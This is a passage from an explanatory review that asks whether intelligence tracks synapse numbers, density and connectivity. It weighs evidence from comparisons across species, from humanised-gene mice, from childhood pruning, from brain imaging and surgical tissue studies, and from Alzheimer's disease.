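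The low count in the macaque's visual cortex is probably real, because a comparison with another rodent shows the same pattern. *Pyramidal cell development*, a review of how cortical neurons grow, compares the macaque with the cane rat, a large African species. In the primary visual cortex, an average macaque neuron has 743 spines on its basal dendrites (those that grow from the base of the cell), and an average cane rat neuron has over ten times as many. But the macaque's visual cortex is more than 40 times as large, and each neuron's dendrites are about a third of the size, so it takes about 120 macaque neurons to cover the part of the visual field that one cane rat neuron covers. Together they have about 89,000 spines, up to 12 times as many as the cane rat neuron. (The review's figure is 110 times, which doesn't fit its other figures.) The macaque therefore has more synapses in total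 for each small patch of the scene, divided among many more cells.

The connections between whole regions of the cortex show a similar difference. *Cell type-specific connectome predicts distributed working memory activity in the mouse brain*, a modelling study, notes that the mouse has a larger share of the possible links between cortical areas than the macaque. It proposes that sparser, more selective wiring allows the areas of a primate's cortex to specialise. This proposal fits the organisation view, but the study does not test it.

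### Mice and humans

Loomba and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, made the equivalent comparison with people. Their human samples were pieces of temporal and frontal cortex that surgeons had removed from two patients to reach tumours beneath. The disease had not primarily affected this tissue. The team preferred it to tissue from epilepsy surgery because years of medication may alter a patient's synapses.

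Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, received about 12,000 synapses in mice and about 15,000 in humans. That is an increase of a quarter, in a cortex three times as thick and with about 1,000 times as many neurons. From mouse to human, the connection fraction therefore falls by a factor of about

1,000 ÷ 1.25 = 800.

The larger change was in which cells connect to which. Interneurons, the local and mostly inhibitory cells of the cortex, were about 2.5 times as common in humans and macaques as in mice. The balance of excitation and inhibition on pyramidal neurons barely changed despite the additional interneurons, which mostly connect to other interneurons. They form a network about ten times as large as in mice. The organisation view predicts this sort of difference, but the study did not test whether it makes people more intelligent.

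Synaptic density appears to be lower in people than in mice. *Of mice and men*, a computer model of both species' cortex built from the shapes of real cells, uses neuron densities that work out at about 20,000 per cubic millimetre in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex and 102,000 in the mouse. If human neurons are a fifth as dense and each receives 1.25 times as many synapses, a cubic millimetre of human cortex has about a quarter as many synapses as one of mouse cortex. In the two large maps described earlier, the MICrONS consortium detected about 523 million synapses in 0.9 cubic millimetres of mouse cortex, while Shapson-Coe's team found 150 million in a cubic millimetre of human cortex. Tang's average of 280 million per cubic millimetre for the human neocortex would make the human density about half that of the mouse.

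Some results suggest that neurons in more intelligent species do receive more connections. Human neurons in layers 2 and 3 have about twice the total length of dendrite that rodent ones have (11.6 millimetres against 5.5), according to *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, so they could receive over a quarter more inputs. The difference appears much larger in Purkinje cells, which are very large neurons in the cerebellum. *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites in the human cerebellum* estimates that a human Purkinje cell has half a million spines, against about 30,000 in a mouse. The human figure is extrapolated from the length of the dendrites and the spacing of their spines. Purkinje cells are also a small minority of the brain's neurons, and few people regard the cerebellum as the main seat of reasoning.

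Neighbouring neurons may be more likely to connect in people as well. Seeman, Campagnola and colleagues (2018), in *Sparse recurrent excitatory connectivity in the microcircuit of the adult mouse and human cortex*, stimulated one neuron at a time and recorded from others close by. Connections between excitatory neurons were sparse in both species, but according to preLights' commentary on the work (2018), they were more common in human cortex than in mouse visual cortex. This is compatible with an 800-fold fall in the connection fraction, because that fraction counts pairs anywhere in the cortex, most of which are far apart and never connect.

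### Twenty-five primates

*Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution* (Sherwood, Miller and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 primate species, from tarsiers to humans, to look for a trend that two species alone can't show. The heaviest brain had 500 times the mass of the lightest. The researchers stained a protein found on the sending side of synapses and counted the stained dots under a light microscope. They studied the primary visual cortex and the inferior temporal cortex, which helps animals recognise objects.

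Synaptic density averaged 256 million per cubic millimetre, close to Tang's figure for humans. It varied by a factor of only 1.9, from the lowest value in a spider monkey to the highest in humans, and showed no trend with brain size. A weak trend is still possible, because the confidence intervals for the exponent that relates density to brain mass run from about −0.05 to 0.06. Between the smallest and the largest brain, density could therefore have fallen by a quarter or risen by 45%, while mass increased 500-fold.

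Larger brains did have more synapses per neuron. Their neurons are further apart, so if each cubic millimetre has the same number of synapses, each neuron gets more of them. By the team's fitted curves, a brain ten times as heavy has about 40 to 60% more synapses per neuron. Humans had the most of any species, up to 5,081. This was more than the trend predicts for a primate with a brain of our size, but the excess was well within what chance could produce in three of the four comparisons and borderline in the fourth (P = 0.05).

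The study sampled only one individual of most species, and synaptic density can vary about as much within a species as it did across these 25. Its figures for synapses per neuron are also cruder than Loomba's, because the team divided the synapses in a group of layers by the neurons in those layers, although many dendrites extend into other layers. So the 5,081 synapses per neuron in Sherwood's human tissue and the 15,000 in Loomba's measure different quantities.

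A constant synaptic density has a consequence for the connection fraction, which Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design of the cerebral cortex*, works out. Suppose that the density of neurons falls with the volume V of the cortex as V^(−α). With synaptic density fixed, inputs per neuron must rise as V^α. The number of neurons is density times volume, so it rises as V^(1−α). Dividing inputs by neurons gives

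connection fraction ∝ V^α ÷ V^(1−α) = V^(2α−1).

In primates α is about 0.12, so the exponent is −0.76, and a cortex ten times as large has about a sixth of the connection fraction. In rodents α is 0.37, so the exponent is −0.26, and the same increase in size only roughly halves the fraction. Karbowski had to assume that synaptic density is constant. Sherwood's measurements later supported this for primates, but comparing mice with people suggests it doesn't hold for mammals in general.

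Inputs per neuron rise with brain size among primates, yet neurons in a macaque's visual cortex have fewer inputs than those in a mouse's. The explanation is probably that primates as a group pack many neurons into their cortex. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution as a consequence of concerted and mosaic changes*, a comparison of cell counts across mammals, found that monkeys have three to five times as many cortical neurons as rodents and even-toed hoofed mammals with a cortex of similar mass. A rodent with a cortex as large as a macaque's would have fewer, larger neurons, presumably with more synapses on each.

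### How researchers rank animals

None of these studies measured intelligence. Sherwood's team related synapses to brain mass, and the comparisons with mice rely on the common judgement that monkeys and people are cleverer. That judgement is safe enough for species this different, but the ranking of most other pairs is much less certain.

One popular ranking of species by intelligence uses the encephalisation quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the brain mass expected for its body size. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* gives 7.5 for humans, 5.3 for bottlenose dolphins, up to 4.8 for monkeys and 0.5 for oxen. But the quotient is itself a measure of anatomy, so using it to score intelligence would make a test of which anatomy goes with intelligence circular.

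Another approach is to judge how complex and flexible a species' behaviour is, as the neurobiologists Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke did in a 2005 review. The ranking then depends on which behaviours an expert has seen and is impressed by. A Scientific American article states that a cow is no smarter than a mouse, although the cow's brain is well over 100 times as large. That may be right, but the article cites no test of it.

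The third approach is to give many species the same tests. MacLean and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of self-control*, tested 567 animals from 36 species on two problems. In one, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The researchers then replaced the tube with a transparent one and recorded how often the animal still went round to the end instead of reaching for the food through the wall. Absolute brain volume predicted the scores better than brain size relative to body size did.

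A shared test is fairer than an expert's impression, but a species can fail it for reasons unrelated to intelligence. It may see the tube differently, want the food more, or never have encountered a transparent object. One test of self-control is also not enough to rank species by their ability to solve many kinds of problem. And if ten related monkey species have large brains and high scores, they may have inherited both from one ancestor, so they don't count as ten independent confirmations. MacLean's and Sherwood's teams corrected for shared ancestry statistically, but many older comparisons did not.

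### Neuron number as a rival

Roth told Scientific American that "the only tight correlation with intelligence" is with the number of neurons in the cortex and how fast they work. Among mammals, a correlation with neuron number is hard to distinguish from one with total synapses, because the two counts rise together. From mouse to human, the number of cortical neurons grows about 1,000-fold while inputs per pyramidal neuron grow by a quarter, so nearly all of the growth in total synapses comes from having more neurons.

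Birds are a better test because their brains are small and tightly packed. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz and colleagues (2016) studied 28 species using the same method of counting nuclei as Azevedo's team. Parrots and songbirds had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. In parrots and corvids (the crow family), an unusually large share of these neurons was in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. The parrots and corvids with the largest brains have at least as many pallial neurons as some monkeys with much bigger brains.

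Corvids also do well on MacLean's tube test. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation despite smaller brains* (Kabadayi and colleagues, 2016) reports that ravens matched chimpanzees on it. Both species passed nearly every time, so the test can't show which is better, but a raven's brain, at about 15 grams, is enough to pass it.

Olkowicz's team counted neurons but not synapses. If a cubic millimetre of a crow's pallium has about as many synapses as one of primate cortex, then a bird with twice as many neurons per gram has about half as many synapses per neuron. A raven with as many neurons as a monkey, in a much smaller forebrain, would also have far fewer synapses in total. The raven's abilities would then be evidence that intelligence depends more on the number of neurons than on total synapses or inputs per neuron. But bird tissue could have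 more synapses per cubic millimetre than primate cortex, and then this argument would fail.

Elephants are a difficult case for almost every simple measure. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that elephants have three times as many neurons as people, but only 5.6 billion of these are in the cerebral cortex, about a third of the human number. Counting only cortical neurons ranks people above elephants, as most researchers would. Counting cortical synapses might put elephants first, because an elephant's cortex has about twice the mass of a human one. At equal synaptic density, it would have about twice as many synapses, and about six times as many per neuron.

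Whales complicate the idea that species with more cortical neurons are more intelligent. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, the cortex of a large-brained animal such as a whale or an elephant has 6 to 11 billion neurons, fewer than a human cortex. But in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen and colleagues (2014) used stereology to estimate about 37 billion in the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, well above the 19 to 23 billion that stereologists find in people. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than tests can show, since researchers can't give them most of the tasks used with apes. But if they are not more intelligent than people, then having more cortical neurons does not guarantee greater intelligence.

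Neither animal counts against the animal version, which makes dense connections necessary for intelligence but not sufficient.

### Insects that learn

An animal that learns well with very few synapses would more directly challenge the idea that intelligence needs a dense web of them. A honeybee has about a million neurons. Even if each had the 7,000 inputs of an average human cortical neuron, the bee would have 7 billion synapses, less than a twenty-thousandth of the number in the human neocortex. Yet bees can learn to find their way through mazes and landscapes about as well as some mammals, according to Scientific American. They can also learn a simple abstract rule. In *The concepts of 'sameness' and 'difference' in an insect* (2001), Giurfa and colleagues trained bees to enter a maze past a colour and then choose the arm marked with the same colour. The bees then matched patterns they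 had never seen in training, and other bees learned to pick the item that differed.

For the fruit fly there is an actual count. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, mapped every neuron in the brain of one female fly and found 139,255 of them, with about 50 million synapses. That comes to 360 inputs per neuron, a small fraction of the human figure. Fruit flies can still learn, for example, to avoid a smell that has come with an electric shock. The fly's connection fraction is up to

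5 × 10⁷ ÷ (1.4 × 10⁵)² ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻³,

or about 1 in 400. This is more than 10,000 times the highest estimate for the human brain given earlier.

Insects show that learning doesn't always require thousands of inputs per neuron or trillions of synapses. Whether they also refute the claim that animal intelligence requires a dense web of synapses depends on whether bees count as intelligent. Bees learn a few kinds of task very efficiently, but nobody has shown that they can solve anything like the range of problems that a monkey or a raven can.

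### A human gene in mice

Species differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of synapses. Changing synapses within one species comes closer, and the best evidence of this kind supports the view that dense synapses are necessary for intelligence.

After the human line split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos, the gene SRGAP2 duplicated several times. One of the copies, SRGAP2C, interferes with the original, which regulates how synapses develop. According to Sherwood and colleagues' summary of the research, this interference makes synapses take longer to mature and gives pyramidal neurons more spines.

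Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *A human-specific modifier of cortical connectivity and circuit function*, studied mice that carried the human gene SRGAP2C. Neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the cortex received more synapses than usual in these mice, and the extra excitatory ones came from both nearby and distant neurons in the cortex. The team then trained mice to tell textures apart with their whiskers, a task that depends on the cortex. Mice with the gene were better at learning the task. They also differed from ordinary mice in how many layer 2 and 3 neurons responded to a touch.

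This is stronger evidence than a correlation across species, because the mice were made to differ in one gene. It supports N2, the premise that synapses contribute to intelligence, and makes it more plausible that extra connections helped early humans. But the gene also alters the pace of development, so the number of synapses may not be the only cause of the improvement. Learning one touch task is also far from general intelligence. And the mice could already learn, so we would expect an improvement even if synapses were useful but not necessary.

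Recent work has focused on how fast synapses mature. Libé-Philippot and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic neoteny of human cortical neurons requires species-specific balancing of SRGAP2-SYNGAP1 cross-inhibition*, transplanted human neurons into the brains of mice. When they reduced the activity of SRGAP2C and another human copy of the gene, SRGAP2B, the synapses matured much faster. This shows that the human copies slow development in human cells, as the mouse studies had implied. The experiment did not test whether slower development makes an animal more intelligent.

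Slow synaptic development isn't common to all primates either. Wildenberg and colleagues found that excitatory synapses appeared and disappeared at about the same number of days after birth in macaques and mice, though they had expected macaque synapses to develop later. Based on earlier data on people and chimpanzees, they suggest that slow synaptic development evolved in the hominids, the family that includes both. If chimpanzees' synapses do develop slowly, SRGAP2C can't be the whole explanation, because chimpanzees don't have the gene.

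### Total synapses rise, and density mostly does not

The four measures behave very differently across the species that researchers have compared.

| Measure | From mouse to human cortex | Among primates, for a brain or cortex ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Total synapses | Up about 1,000-fold | Up about tenfold |
| Inputs per neuron | Up by about a quarter in pyramidal neurons | Up by about 40 to 60% |
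| Synaptic density | Down to between a quarter and a half | No clear change |
| Connection fraction | Down about 800-fold | Down to about a sixth |

Only the total number of synapses rises strongly with intelligence, mainly because more intelligent mammals tend to have more cortical neurons. Inputs per neuron rise modestly among primates and from mouse to human, but the macaque's visual cortex is an exception, and Sherwood's trend is with brain size, not with any test of ability. The evidence is against the claim that more intelligent species have denser connections if "denser" means a higher synaptic density or connection fraction.

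The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the total number of synapses, depending on the threshold. A low threshold, somewhere between a bee's total and a raven's, would be consistent with everything described here, but it would be far below the human figure that people usually cite. A threshold near 10¹⁴ would exclude macaques and ravens, which solve many kinds of problems with smaller brains. If the defender counts only human-level intelligence, people are the only animals left to examine, and the claim about animals adds no predictions to the claim about humans.

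## Do synapse numbers track intelligence among healthy people?

Children lose synapses for years while they get better at almost every kind of problem. Peter Huttenlocher described this loss in 1979, in the frontal cortex study that gave the earlier figure of 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre. He used an electron microscope to examine tissue from 21 people who had died at ages from birth to 90. According to the review *Dendritic Spine Initiation in Brain Development, Learning and Diseases*, synaptic density in newborns was already within the adult range. It peaked between ages one and two at about 50% above the adult average, fell until about 16, and then held steady until old age.

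### Synaptic pruning

Biologists call this loss synaptic pruning. Huttenlocher's counts are better evidence of pruning than of its timing. *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment* points out that he had only one brain from someone aged 7 to 25, and one from someone aged 25 to 50. Synaptic density is also hard to interpret in a growing child, because it falls when tissue expands even if no synapses disappear.

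Petanjek and colleagues (2011) instead counted spines along the dendrites of human prefrontal neurons. Spine density peaked at age three and kept falling into the twenties, according to *Postnatal development of layer III pyramidal cells*, a study of marmosets that compares them with people. Earlier work by Petanjek's group had found that these dendrites stop lengthening at about two. If their length then stays the same, the falling density means that each neuron loses spines, and therefore inputs. Huttenlocher's densities imply a loss of a third (from 1.5 times the adult level to 1), whereas *Maturational Changes in Prefrontal and Amygdala Circuits in Adolescence* puts the loss at about half of all prefrontal spines and synapses.

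This counts against the idea that more synapses always make a person more intelligent. If ability followed the number of synapses, people would be most intelligent as toddlers. Toddlers also lack years of experience, so the comparison doesn't show that their extra synapses do harm. But something other than the number of synapses must explain why people become more capable as they grow up, and one candidate is the selection of which synapses to keep. Petanjek and colleagues note in *The Protracted Maturation of Associative Layer IIIC Pyramidal Neurons* that experience changes neurons most easily during the years of surplus. That fits premise C2 of the capacity view, on which extra synapses can make learning easier without being indispensable.

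Pruning is not evidence against the claim that intelligence needs many synapses. It removes a third or a half of them, but adults still have about 150 trillion in the neocortex, which is above the usual threshold of 100 trillion. Pruning would challenge that threshold only if it left a small fraction of the usual adult number without reducing ability.

Pruning can remove far more spines in one region of the cortex than in another. According to *Pyramidal cell development*, neurons in every area of a young monkey's cortex have about 30 spines per 10 micrometres at the densest part of their dendrites. Pruning reduces this to about 6 in the primary visual cortex but only to about 25 in the prefrontal cortex. A region can therefore work well after losing four-fifths of its peak spine density. Someone who thinks dense synapses are necessary for intelligence could reply that neurons in the prefrontal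 cortex, which is more closely involved in planning and reasoning, keep most of their spines.

Brain scans of children suggest that the timing of these changes matters. The cortex thickens in childhood and then thins from around puberty. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* (Goriounova and Mansvelder, 2019) reviews evidence that in children with higher IQs the thickening lasts longer and the thinning that follows is equally vigorous. The positive correlation between grey matter and intelligence is strongest at around age ten but becomes negative at twelve, so a study's result may depend on the age of the children scanned. Researchers often attribute the thinning to pruning, but an ordinary MRI scan can't distinguish lost synapses from other changes, such as new insulation on fibres in the deepest layers.

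### Neurite density in adults

Comparing adults of similar ages avoids most of these problems, but it is a weaker test of whether dense synapses are necessary for intelligence, because probably no healthy adult lacks most of the usual synapses. Among the 94 Danes described earlier, the number of neurons in the neocortex varied by a factor of only about two.

Genç, Fraenz and colleagues (2018), in *Diffusion markers of dendritic density and arborization in gray matter*, found that people whose cortex was less densely filled with axons and dendrites (together called neurites) did slightly better on reasoning tests. They used diffusion MRI, which measures how water moves through tissue. Water inside a neurite moves mainly along it, water between cells can spread in more directions, and water in open fluid moves equally in all directions. A model called NODDI uses these differences to estimate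 how much of the signal from each small cube of tissue comes from each type of water. The share from inside neurites serves as a measure of neurite density. The model also estimates how widely the neurites fan out (orientation dispersion), which the team treated as a marker of how much dendrites branch.

The team scanned 259 healthy adults aged 18 to 40 and gave them 28 matrix puzzles, the missing-shape questions described earlier. They then repeated the analysis on 498 adults from the Human Connectome Project, an American imaging database. These people had taken a different matrix test, and their scans had a finer resolution. The correlations with test scores, after adjusting for age and sex, were:

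| Measure of the cortex | 259 adults | 498 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Neurite density | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Orientation dispersion | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Volume | +0.20 | +0.19 |

Squaring the correlations shows that neurite density accounts for 1 to 2% of the differences in scores, dispersion for 2 to 4%, and cortical volume for about 4%. These effects are small, but they had the same signs in two samples with different tests and scanners, so chance is a less likely explanation. In a regression that included all the study's brain measures, neurite density still helped to predict scores in both samples, but dispersion did so only in the first.

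Genç and colleagues suggest that more intelligent people have a sparser network with fewer unnecessary connections, which reduces noise and energy use. They relate this to pruning, but they scanned each adult only once, so they could not tell whether people with low neurite density had lost more connections in childhood or had never grown them.

The scan also doesn't count synapses. Neurite density measures the share of tissue filled by axons and dendrites, and the same length of dendrite can have very different numbers of synapses. Wildenberg's 75-day-old macaque had nearly three times as many synapses per micrometre of dendrite as the adult. Lower neurite density could go with fewer synapses per cubic millimetre, but the scan can't show that it does.

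Higher scorers also tended to have a larger cortex, so they probably had slightly more neurites in total despite the lower density. The published regression coefficients allow a rough estimate. A score one standard deviation higher went with about 7 cubic centimetres more cortex, or roughly 1%, and with a neurite density about 0.15 percentage points lower. If neurites fill at least a third of the cortex, the lower density reduces the amount in each cubic centimetre by less than 0.5%, which the extra volume more than offsets. The finding is evidence against a benefit from density, but having more neurites in total could still be beneficial.

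Later work has not clearly confirmed the negative link. Brito, Cabeen and Laidlaw (2025), in *General Microstructure Factor Analysis of Diffusion MRI in Gray-Matter Predicts Cognitive Scores*, analysed about 1,000 adults from the Human Connectome Project. They combined the values from 68 regions of the cortex into one overall score for each NODDI measure and compared these with results on seven tests, including vocabulary, memory and processing speed. Neither neurite density nor dispersion was significantly related to any of the test results. Only the share of freely moving water was, with a higher share linked to better reading, vocabulary and card sorting. This suggests that the negative link does not extend to mental ability in general, but it is not a failed replication, because none of the seven was a matrix test. The evidence is also not independent, since the data come from the same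 project as the larger of the two samples that Genç and colleagues used.

In white matter the link appears to be positive. *Scientists identify a crucial brain feature connecting genetics to intelligence* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Christina Stammen, Genç and others of more than 500 healthy young adults, most of them students. The researchers used a broad set of tests to calculate each participant's general intelligence factor, or g, which underlies a person's scores on different mental tests. Higher neurite density was associated with higher g in 18 of 64 fibre bundles. Neither the dispersion of the fibres nor their insulation was related to g. Stammen told Dolan that the effects were very small.

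Both results can be true. Neurite density in white matter depends on long-range axons, whereas in the cortex it depends mostly on dendrites and local axons. A brain with more long-range fibres and a less densely filled cortex would fit both findings and be consistent with the organisation view. However, in their 2018 study, Genç and colleagues found no significant link between scores and neurite density averaged over all the white matter. The positive result may depend on examining separate bundles or on using a broader set of tests.

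The link with the size of the cortex is more consistent. Goriounova and Mansvelder cite a meta-analysis of 88 studies of over 8,000 people that found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and intelligence. In *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025) analysed the cortex's surface area and thickness separately in 11,289 British adults. Total surface area accounted for 2.7% of the differences in scores on a short reasoning test, while average thickness accounted for hardly any. If the extra surface is more of the same tissue, it adds to total synapses but not to inputs per neuron, which would support C4, the premise that more capacity brings more ability.

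It is less clear whether cortical surface area influences intelligence or the reverse. Chou and colleagues also used inherited genetic variants to look for causes, and found signs of influence in both directions. Genes may act through the brain's wiring as well as its size. *Structural architecture and brain network efficiency link polygenic scores to intelligence* found that people with more of the variants associated with intelligence and education tended to have both a larger cortical surface and fibre networks that connected regions more efficiently.

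### Neurons from surgical patients

Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues (2018), in *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence*, studied 46 patients who had surgery for epilepsy or tumours and had taken IQ tests. To reach diseased tissue deeper in the brain, surgeons removed a piece of temporal cortex that showed no sign of disease. The team kept slices of it alive, recorded from individual neurons, and filled some of them with dye to trace their dendrites.

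Patients with higher IQs had larger neurons. Across 25 patients and 72 neurons, IQ correlated with the total length of a neuron's dendrites (0.51) and the number of branch points (0.46). When a neuron fires repeatedly, its electrical pulses rise more slowly, but they slowed less in patients with higher IQs. In patients with an IQ above 100, pulses in rapid sequences still rose at 84% of the speed of the first pulse, compared with 74% in the other patients. The first pulse was equally fast in both groups.

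The team used computer models of the 72 neurons to explain how size and speed might be related. A large dendrite draws more current away from the place where the pulse begins, which makes the voltage there change more abruptly. In the models, the neurons with the longest dendrites could time their pulses to match inputs that varied 400 to 500 times a second, while smaller neurons could do so only up to about 200. On this account, larger dendrites make a neuron's output more precise, whether or not they also add synapses, which the researchers did not count.

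The correlation of 0.51 is much larger than any found with scans, but much less certain. With 25 patients, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.75. The team typically had only two or three traced neurons per patient. Correlations reported from small studies also tend to be too large, because a weak correlation in a small sample is seldom statistically significant and so is less likely to attract attention.

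The patients were not typical of healthy people either. Their average IQ was 90, and 41 of the 46 were taking epilepsy drugs, which Loomba's team had worried might alter synapses. Disease or drugs could conceivably both lower IQ and shrink dendrites. The researchers found no correlation between the patients' disease history and either their IQ or the properties of their neurons, although a sample of this size could miss a moderate effect.

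At first sight, these results contradict those of Genç and colleagues, who associated higher intelligence with fewer neurites in a given volume. But the two teams measured different quantities, which are related by

dendrite length per mm³ = neurons per mm³ × dendrite length per neuron.

If each neuron's dendrites are 20% longer but there are 25% fewer neurons in each cubic millimetre, the total dendrite length per cubic millimetre is 1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90 times the original, so the tissue is less densely filled even though each neuron is larger. Something like this happens across primate species, where larger brains have more widely spaced neurons with more synapses on each. Neither team measured neuron spacing, so nobody knows whether it also explains differences between people.

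The teams' interpretations are harder to reconcile, because Genç and colleagues depict more intelligent people's neurons as having smaller dendrites with fewer branches, whereas Goriounova and colleagues saw the opposite. Their direct measurements deserve more weight here. A scan that finds less varied fibre directions does not show that individual neurons have fewer branches, since many branches can run nearly parallel. But the surgical samples came from one part of the temporal lobe, so neurons elsewhere in the cortex may not follow the same pattern.

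In the surgical study, Goriounova and colleagues also found that the temporal cortex was thicker in patients with higher IQs, and they propose that larger dendrites contribute to this thickness. The finding fits poorly with larger samples. Among the 11,289 adults whom Chou and colleagues studied, average cortical thickness was barely related to intelligence. After they adjusted for average thickness, people with a thicker middle temporal region tended to score slightly lower. Larger neurons may still matter, but a thicker cortex is not a reliable sign of them.

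### A protein that marks synapses

Individual synapses are too small to show up on a scan of a living brain, but a scanner can measure a protein they contain. The sending side of a synapse stores its chemical transmitter in tiny sacs called vesicles, and most synapses have a protein called SV2A in the vesicle membranes. According to *Evaluation of [11C]UCB-A positron emission tomography in human brains*, SV2A is found in the same places as synaptophysin, long the standard protein marker of synapses. To measure SV2A, researchers inject a slightly radioactive compound that binds to it. Positron emission tomography (PET) then detects the radiation and shows how much of the compound has collected in each brain region. More SV2A presumably means more synaptic terminals.

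Most of this research has been on patients, including people with Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia. *Synaptic changes in psychiatric and neurological disorders* found that 20 of 24 studies linked lower SV2A to poorer cognition. Shatalina, Onwordi and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between SV2A levels, neural activity, and cognitive function*, looked for such a link in 25 healthy adults aged 20 to 59. In one task, participants saw a letter and a number together. If the pair was green, they said whether the letter was a vowel or a consonant, and if it was blue, whether the number was odd or even. People respond more slowly when the colour has just changed, and the extra time is called the switch cost.

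SV2A levels in six brain regions accounted for 45% of the differences in switch cost. People with more SV2A tended to switch faster, and the correlation between SV2A and switch cost was between −0.42 and −0.59 in five of the regions. In the other task, which tested working memory, people judged whether a letter matched the one shown one or two steps before. SV2A was not significantly related to their accuracy.

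The 45% probably overstates the link, because a statistical model with several brain measures and 22 or 23 people can fit random noise quite well. For working memory, the same method accounted for 11% of the differences, but when the researchers shuffled the data to break any real link, it did at least as well 78% of the time. The task-switching result was better than about 98% of shuffles, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the model would probably predict less in a new group of people.

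The study was also too small for its negative result to mean much. A study needs about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. (The paper's figure of 47 would be about right for a correlation of 0.4.) Even if SV2A were as closely related to working memory as neurite density is to reasoning, a study of this size would probably miss it.

It is also uncertain how well SV2A reflects the number of synapses. Shatalina and colleagues note that people might differ in how many vesicles they have per synapse, or in how much SV2A each vesicle contains. PET has a resolution of about 3 millimetres, and a cube of cortex that wide would contain about 7.6 billion synapses at the density Tang's group measured. The scan averages over all of them and cannot distinguish excitatory synapses from inhibitory ones. SV2A levels also varied little between participants, as expected if healthy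 adults have similar synaptic densities. This small variation limits how much density could explain differences in intelligence.

The result is still the most direct evidence that healthy people with more synaptic terminals do better at a mental task. It supports N2, the premise that the work of synapses makes people intelligent, but only for switching quickly between two simple rules, which is a much narrower ability than solving many kinds of problem. Only three of the 25 participants were women, because the team had matched the group to patients in a schizophrenia study, and the finding needs to be tested in a larger and more mixed sample.

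### Connections between regions

The largest of these studies examined long-range connections instead of synapses. In the preprint *General cognitive function and the brain’s structural connectome*, Buchanan, Moodie and colleagues (2026) analysed diffusion scans from 38,824 people in three British cohorts. A connectome is a map of the brain's connections, in this case between 85 regions. Software traced paths through the white matter by following the directions in which water moves most easily. The researchers estimated how strongly two regions were connected from the number of traced paths, or streamlines, between them. A streamline is not an axon, and the map leaves out the local connections within each region, which contain a large share of the cortex's synapses.

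People with more streamlines tended to have higher g. For each region, the team calculated how well its neighbours in the network were connected to one another and compared this with g. Averaged over the 85 regions, a value one standard deviation higher went with a g score 0.10 standard deviations higher. The association was significant in 72 of the regions, so it was not confined to a few pathways.

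The average effect fell from 0.10 to 0.03 when the researchers corrected streamline counts for the volume of each region. The counts had a correlation of 0.80 with total brain volume, so a person with many streamlines usually had a large brain.

Correcting for brain size may remove too much, though. Software finds more streamlines in a larger brain partly because there is more tissue to trace, and the correction should remove that part of the effect. But a larger brain may also have more long-range axons, which may be one reason why people with larger brains tend to score higher. If so, the correction also removes a real effect. Buchanan and colleagues think that much of the lost effect may be real, and they report uncorrected counts in their main results, partly because this type of correction has known flaws.

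Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The researchers also combined all 818 connections into a score and used it to predict g in 18,642 people whose data they had set aside. The predictions based on streamline counts correlated with actual g at 0.26. In earlier studies, brain volume alone correlated with g at about 0.3, so a detailed count of connections does not seem to predict intelligence better than brain size does.

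Two other measures were almost unrelated to brain volume. One is how strongly water movement is concentrated in a single direction, which is higher where fibres are well aligned and insulated. The other is how freely water moves overall, which is lower in intact tissue. Both were related to g in the direction expected if healthier fibres help. In the largest cohort, their average effect was about 0.05 per region. This gives some support to O1, the premise that networks with similar numbers of connections can differ in intelligence.

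Some of that difference may come from ageing or disease rather than from how healthy brains are built. In the largest cohort, whose members were 45 or older, the links with these two measures grew stronger with age, as would be expected if the scans were detecting damage from ageing. Some participants also had neurological conditions. In the oldest cohort, 76 of the 603 people had scans that showed signs of a stroke. Excluding people with such conditions weakened the associations between g and the network as a whole by 1 to 7% in the largest cohort and by 2 to 28% in the oldest.

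## What happens when synapses or brain tissue are missing, or synapses are in excess

Disease, surgery and abnormal development can change the number of synapses far more than it varies among healthy adults. These cases therefore test the human version of the claim more directly, especially N2, the premise that a brain with far fewer synapses would be far less intelligent.

### Alzheimer's disease

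Pathologists identify Alzheimer's disease by plaques of amyloid protein between brain cells and tangles of tau protein inside them. In 1991 Robert Terry and colleagues examined the frontal cortex of autopsied brains. The patients' earlier scores on mental tests correlated much more strongly with the density of synapses, estimated by staining a synaptic protein, than with the plaques or tangles. According to the review *The clinical promise of biomarkers of synapse damage or loss*, electron microscope counts of synapses also correlated strongly with scores on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a screening test for dementia.

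People with Alzheimer's disease lose many synapses, but far from all of them. Two to four years after diagnosis, neurons in the frontal and temporal cortex have 25 to 35% fewer synapses each, according to *Alzheimer's Disease*, a review of the condition and a possible drug for it. The review puts the loss at 44 to 55% in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. People with mild cognitive impairment, often an early stage of the disease, have lost fewer synapses. *Alzheimer Disease Pathogenesis* describes synapse counts in one layer of the hippocampus that were 13% lower in such people than in healthy ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

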